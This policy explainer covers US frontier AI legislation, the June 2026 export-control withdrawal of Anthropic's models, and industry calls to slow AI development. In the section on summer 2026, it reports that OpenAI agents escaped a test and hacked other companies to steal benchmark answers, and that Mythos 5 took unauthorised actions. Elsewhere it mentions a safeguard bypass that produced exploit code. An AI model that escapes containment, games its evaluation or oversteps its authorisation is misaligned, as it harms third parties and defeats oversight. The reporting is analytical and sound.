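### Support for the bill and its status

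Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor from Florida, says the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He likes that it leaves technical standards to the evaluators, who can change them as the technology changes.

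FRONTIER kept the feature of the June draft that critics disliked most. The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later action. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte got further with a narrower bill to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, into law. A committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

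### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the company called for binding regulation that went beyond transparency and wanted state laws to remain unless Congress matched or exceeded its proposals. It also wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress to put the framework into legal language. The bill angered many people who had welcomed the framework.

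| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a federal licence, which officials can revoke | Certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| Standards | Officials set minimum requirements and update them | Officials cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department orders it, and courts review the order later | The Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
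| State laws | Cancels rules on transparency, evaluation and incident reporting | Cancels similar rules and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits (reported in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The company under evaluation could pay the evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but the evaluator could still hope to be hired again.

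According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let a court block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Some headlines focused on these numbers, but FRONTIER and California's law use the same ones. The exact numbers matter little for extinction risk, because extinction would far exceed any such threshold.

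The court procedure matters more. The Commerce Department would have to make its own case, and the judge would give no special weight to its opinion or the evaluator's. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model running. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since the government's case would rest on it. But a company could exploit the one-sided wording, and weeks of argument might be too long if a model had started copying itself.

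Calvin also thought the draft would make it harder for a court to restrict a model than it is today, because it took that power away from the states. A developer's own state can currently ask its courts to stop a dangerous activity under general laws. Such a case might well fail, but the draft would prevent a state from bringing one on grounds of catastrophic risk.

Hashim, one of the harshest critics of Anthropic's draft bill, considers it better than FRONTIER in a few respects. It has good rules on how companies protect their systems, and it covers models that break out of containment and AI that automates AI research, which are among the most likely routes to a loss of control. Congress could add these provisions to FRONTIER without accepting the rest of the draft.

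### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, then gave a longer answer, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints with objections. Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise the draft to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether companies can shut down their models.

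Cimino defended the role of the courts because the government could abuse a power to halt models. Anthropic had reason to worry about this because of the forced withdrawal in June and the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which it was fighting in court. Mowshowitz accepts that abuse is a serious concern but thinks officials must be able to stop a model before arguing about it, since some AI disasters cannot be undone. FRONTIER's 45-day orders come closer to allowing this, and its deadlines and later court review offer some protection against abuse.

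Cimino also said that some members of Congress would not pass any AI law unless it limited regulation elsewhere. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the company's opening offer was weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress.

On December 1, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had again asked for federal rules on all frontier companies and that Anthropic's proposals had met "a chilly reception" elsewhere. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said that congressional offices had requested the legislative text, that the company's team had gone further than intended, and that he had not read the text himself.

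### When a weak federal law is worse than none

A weak federal law that leaves state laws alone can do harm mainly by making legislators think they have solved the problem. Preemption adds a greater harm, because it overrides the laws states have already passed and blocks those they might pass later.

Suppose existing state laws lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and there is a 1-in-4 chance that some state will adopt a stricter law that lowers it by another 0.08. The expected reduction from state laws is then 0.03 points. A federal law that preempts state laws and lowers the risk by 0.02 points would reduce it twice as much as existing state laws do, but by less than the expected reduction without a federal law.

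This result could be reversed if officials can strengthen the federal law later, or if the states are unlikely to do much more. Governors in California and New York have already rejected bans on dangerous releases, which suggests there is only a modest chance of stricter state laws. FRONTIER would also let the federal government stop models, a power the states have so far declined to create. It would probably reduce the risk more than the state laws it would replace, even if the preemption were permanent.

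Anthropic's draft fails the same test because it would have cancelled state laws while preventing officials from raising the federal standard. Only Congress could have improved that standard. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that preempts state safety rules should at least create federal rules that can evolve.

Chemical regulation shows the risk of relying on Congress to fix a rigid law. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to show that a restriction was the least burdensome way to deal with a danger. In 1991 a federal court used that requirement to overturn most of the agency's ban on asbestos, which causes cancer. Congress didn't remove the requirement until 2016, 40 years after the original law, and the chemical industry accepted the stronger law partly because it limited new state restrictions. Preempting state laws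 can therefore help Congress pass a better federal law.

### The case for one national standard

Even people who want strict rules have reasons to prefer a federal law. A state might struggle to stop a company based elsewhere, and its officials usually cannot see classified evidence about weapons or foreign hackers. California's legislature now sets much of the country's AI policy, though people in Ohio or Texas cannot vote for its members. Fifty different sets of rules could also burden developers without making anyone safer, because engineers would spend time reporting the same facts in different forms.

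The last argument is weak for now because the three frontier safety laws are so similar that companies can mostly follow them with one set of procedures. The argument would become stronger if many states wrote conflicting rules, for example on how to test a model or when to shut it down.

None of these reasons requires Congress to forbid stricter state rules. Federal law often sets a minimum that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage. A federal minimum for AI would protect people in states with no AI law and leave other states free to experiment, but it would benefit companies much less than preemption. Congress could also let preemption expire after a few years, as in the June draft. Companies would then have to justify a renewal to Congress when legislators would know more about the risks.

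### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Critics have accused Anthropic of two different versions of it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the company was using fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. After the leak, safety advocates accused the company of seeking rules too weak to restrain it.

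The first accusation fits FRONTIER poorly, because its most expensive duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. The second is more persuasive against Anthropic's draft, in which the company would choose an evaluator that had certified itself. Investors have paid for enormous amounts of computing and expect a return, so even a company whose leaders sincerely fear AI has a strong financial reason to prefer rules that do not delay its products.

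Companies know things that legislators need to know, such as how a model behaves before release, so excluding them from the drafting would produce worse laws. A better safeguard is to keep them from controlling the provisions that determine how strict the law is. For example, independent officials could assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a fee on the industry.

FRONTIER is also vulnerable to capture. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, and its Secretary would appoint the official who licenses evaluators. A Secretary friendly to the industry could license lenient evaluators, raise the thresholds and never issue an emergency order. The states could do little about it because they would have lost the right to write their own rules on the same subjects.

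### What the new Congress could change

Unless the FRONTIER Act passes first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will choose the committee leaders and decide which bills get a vote. They can also hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without the president's agreement.

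Passing a law will be harder. The Senate's 60-vote rule will remain an obstacle, and so will Trump, who has tried to weaken state AI laws and favours voluntary federal reviews of new models. He may be willing to sign strict rules only if they preempt state laws, so any deal will probably still trade state laws for federal rules after the majority changes.

The terms could improve, though. Democratic leaders can now keep a bill with broad preemption from reaching a vote, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January. Without a federal deal, companies will face more state regulation, so they have a reason to accept stricter federal rules than they would have in 2025. Democrats could offer to preempt only the state rules that the federal law replaces, and only for a few years, and insist on emergency powers in return. If Trump refuses, Democrats will still have a finished bill to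 offer the next president in 2029.

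## The US government's use of export controls to withdraw two models

In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Congress had passed no law that let federal officials halt a dangerous model, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### A voluntary framework for testing models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from wide release. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and it left the National Security Agency to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

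Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other outside partner received it. Officials would also help choose those partners. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have used the order to create one, because it relied on no statute that allows this.

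### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Teiss, a cybersecurity news site, cited a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

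Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

The official reason was an unacceptable risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

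The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the method enabled a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that recalling models for such a flaw would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

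Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, and all of them could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government also had the Amazon report and could have run the same comparison before sending the letter.

### The legal power that Commerce used

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of sensitive goods, software and technical information. Under the department's regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Officials had already used such letters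 to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Commerce cited two provisions in its letter to Anthropic. One covers exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told teiss that the department had never used it before.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several weak points in this reasoning. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software remotely is not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The military intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, but the letter applied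 to foreigners from every country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a customer sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The government could answer that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own system on enough replies. But the regulations on sharing technology with foreigners in the United States exempt compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer that too with effort. Rozenshtein still considers the legal theory plausible, because the rules might cover some of a model's output, such as instructions for a cyberattack.

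No court settled the question. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

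### What ended the restriction

In a letter on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He credited the talks with "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal.

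By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by the company: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, as well as staff and computing power for their tests.

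Some of this probably improved security. But the government had published no standard that Anthropic could have consulted on June 9 to learn what it had to do, and other developers could not tell whether the same terms would satisfy officials next time.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model before its release. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on June 26 it released the model only to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

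OpenAI complied but argued in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems and other users. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

This time officials sent no export control letter. They may not have needed one, since OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best products overnight. A request can work almost as well as an order if the company expects a refusal to lead to an order. A request is also harder to challenge in court, because the company has formally agreed to it.

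### Licensing without a statute

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that these steps together amounted to a licensing system, though he conceded that no single step did. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he writes that they let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. Conner returned to the subject in October on the legal site Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

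People with quite different politics agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the supposedly voluntary programme an involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute told Fortune (2026) that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's policy.

"Licensing" is a fair description of how these models were released, but the term normally means a general rule that every developer must follow. The Commerce Department imposed a legal requirement on one company after it had released its models, while OpenAI agreed to wait for approval before releasing its own. Neither company needed permission to train a model.

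The administration finished its voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it, which makes it hard to say more about how the system works. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and also asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials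 had refused despite a September agreement with the group.

The government has good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass. Neither reason applies to the rest of the framework, so the government could publish which kinds of model are covered, how long a review may last and how a company can appeal.

### Whether the government could do this for extinction risk

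In its June executive order, the US administration boasts of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. Ten days after the signing, senior officials took one of the world's most capable models off the market everywhere, whereas the European Commission's recall power covers only Europe. They did it in an afternoon, without a vote in Congress or a new agency. A lack of administrative capacity therefore cannot be the whole reason governments have done so little to restrict frontier models.

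The withdrawal was easy partly because Anthropic is an American company that keeps its models on computers it controls, and because it obeyed. A letter, like a European recall, could not have withdrawn downloaded copies of an open model, and it would have had little effect on a Chinese developer.

Deciding which model to stop takes far more expertise than stopping it. If the account in teiss is right, the government approved Fable 5 and then reversed itself within days because of a report whose importance was disputed. Approving a model that could cause a catastrophe would be a much worse mistake than stopping a safe one. Officials need good tests and people who can interpret them to avoid both mistakes.

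#### The danger of political misuse

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. In September Lutnick told Axios, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

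The request to OpenAI two weeks after the letter suggests that the security concern was at least partly real. Conner accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was motivated by security or by a grudge, and a president could abuse the power with little fear of discovery. Conner's example is an administration that secretly gives one party early access to the best models before an election. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the competitor.

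#### A short halt, over hacking

This measure lasted 19 days, but one against extinction might have to last for years. Rozenshtein notes that both sides wanted it to end quickly, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The episode shows that officials will accept a brief interruption, but it is little evidence of whether they would keep a profitable model off the market indefinitely. The arrangement could also disappear quickly, since it rests on an executive order and on an export power that no court has confirmed applies to AI models.

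The letter also came after Anthropic had trained and released the models, and it concerned foreign hackers rather than loss of control. Anthropic's American employees could still use both models, including to develop more capable ones. An export rule limits this internal use mainly by restricting the company's foreign staff.

The government's classified tests might still help somewhat, because a model that escapes its developer would probably need to be good at hacking. But the tests could miss a model that is only moderately good at hacking but excellent at AI research.

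#### A power with rules

Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for a government power to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. After the withdrawal, Anthropic repeated that it wanted such a power in law. Its draft bill would require officials to persuade a court before blocking a model, and some critics later linked the bill to Anthropic's experience of the withdrawal. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

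The events of June show that a president can already exercise much of the control over AI that a law of this kind would grant, at least until a court rules otherwise. Some people oppose such a law because they fear giving any president that control. If Congress rejects it, companies will still be subject to the export-control power, which has no public standard for when officials may use it and no tested way to appeal.

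## The companies' call for a coordinated slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way for companies and governments to slow AI development together. They wanted it ready for use if AI research starts moving too fast for people to control, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Several company heads have since endorsed the idea, and two companies have held back some of their own work for a few weeks at a time.

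### From separate promises to a joint one

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular precaution if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without safeguards against this use. Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

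People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears. But each company wrote its own limits, tested its own models and could change its policy. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which makes its promise weakest during a race, when people would need it most.

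On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

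### The letter of July 28

Employees of several companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

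The number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). They included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and senior safety staff at Google. By the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz pointed out that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, was missing.

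Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories. He said "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, who had since joined OpenAI, also signed. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

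The letter does not specify what dangerous ability or rate of progress should start a slowdown, or who would decide. This made it easier to sign, but even if a government built all the tools for a slowdown, the companies could still disagree about whether to use them.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, called the letter "softpedaling". He objected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies' computers, while many signatories privately meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many important people to sign. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, backed the letter within a week and went further, calling for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier"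 Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best outside evidence on the signatories' main concern comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

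Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks.

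METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, Anthropic would progress at only about 1.2 times its old rate without help from AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

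A doubling could be a one-off gain in productivity, like that from a better programming tool, or the start of runaway progress, in which each model speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did. The two would look much the same at first, so METR's findings are a better argument for preparing to slow down, which is roughly what the signatories asked for, than for stopping immediately.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company had the right to remove confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but withholding such evidence would be a problem for any joint slowdown,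 since each company would have to convince its rivals that it was keeping the agreement.

The same investigation exposed a weakness of if-then commitments, which is that a company that judges its own threshold can settle a close case in its own favour without lying. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its report was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR agreed that the company's July models carried little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

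### The incidents and statements of summer 2026

On July 21, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got out of a closed test and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were being tested on hacking ability and stole the answers from Hugging Face to get a better score. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

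Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. Even so, several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. Nolan reported at the end of July that OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode had crossed that threshold. The company shut down the research model involved and, in August, paused some training for two weeks. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the episode the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

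Anthropic also reported two incidents in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model had continued to treat the test as a simulation despite evidence that it was on the real internet. Around the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies brought in METR to investigate.

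On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important colleagues who were staying agreed publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

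Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown himself, citing AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over computers across the entire internet. He had opposed a slowdown in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

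Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks in some countries already have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
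3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the other companies responded that day. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. Company heads also appeared at the United Nations, where President Trump rejected a slowdown.

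On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei welcomed it because it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The July letter's signatories had asked the government to help with what companies could not do alone, but the accord mostly left the work to the companies.

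### What the companies have slowed

The summer pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic followed accidents, and each lasted a few weeks. Anthropic has since gone further without a new accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced several voluntary measures and proposed principles for a federal law that would include speed limits on self-improvement.

The largest delay was to Anthropic's next model. The company moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January to improve security and safety training. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a company that made no progress for six weeks would have a time horizon just under a quarter shorter than otherwise. Anthropic lost less than that because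 its other work continued. It reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement directly. At present it delays the company very little. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, going without it for 14 days loses a little over two days of progress. If a model made research ten times faster, the same wait would lose nearly 13 days, so the rule slows the company more as the danger grows.

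A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, if training took no time. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would allow four to six at most. Anthropic describes its own wait as experimental and may lengthen it, but it also decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Musk and Hassabis supported a policy, but neither announced a delay at his own company that day. Anthropic's progress has hardly been slow, since METR's estimate of twice the old rate covers a period that includes the company's summer pause.

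### Why a company may race even if it prefers a slowdown

Game theorists usually model this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell of the table, the first number shows how good the result is for A, and the second shows the same for B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
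| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, because racing wins it B's customers. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing, because A would lose its customers by slowing and most of the danger would remain. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if they slowed down together.

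A simple promise doesn't help, because each company would still gain by breaking it. Verification can change the best choice. Suppose both agree to slow, and outside evaluators catch a cheater with probability *p*. The other company then starts racing too, so the cheater ends up with 1 instead of 4. On average, cheating is worth:

4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

When *p* is above 1/3, this is less than the 3 that A gets for keeping the agreement. The evaluators can therefore miss some cheating and still deter it, but they have to be quick. If they catch the cheater so late that it keeps half of its advantage, it gets 2.5 instead of 1, and *p* must be above 2/3 to deter cheating.

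Good verification also makes it safer for a company to slow down first. If evaluators catch half of all cheating, and A would start racing as soon as they caught B cheating, A should slow only if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow too. If they catch 90%, a 6% chance that B will slow is enough. But both companies racing remains a stable result, since neither gains by slowing if it is certain that the other won't. They still need someone to bring them together at the start, which is one reason to involve a government.

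The model may not fit people who sincerely fear extinction. If a company wins the race to an uncontrollable AI, the people who run it die along with everyone else. If this danger lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, A prefers to slow whenever B does, and needs verification only to confirm that B is slowing. The more seriously company heads take the risk, the less they should be tempted to cheat. But they might disagree about the size of the risk, and a single company head who thinks the risk is negligible could restart the race.

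### Whether the companies could stop by themselves

Critics with quite different politics have told the companies to slow down without waiting for others. Sacks wrote on the day of Amodei's September essay that if the companies did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it complains about and does not want an industry leader to set the pace at all.

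The companies' main reply is that they face a prisoner's dilemma. A company that stopped alone would lose its customers to less careful companies and barely delay AI. Amodei adds that a leading company can improve the whole industry. When researchers choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He expects this to work best for whichever company is ahead.

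US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so companies that jointly delayed their models could face lawsuits even if their reason was safety. Amodei says some forms of coordination would therefore need government support. But the law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own, inviting evaluators in, or publishing the conditions under which it would accept a joint limit. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed the July letter but wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

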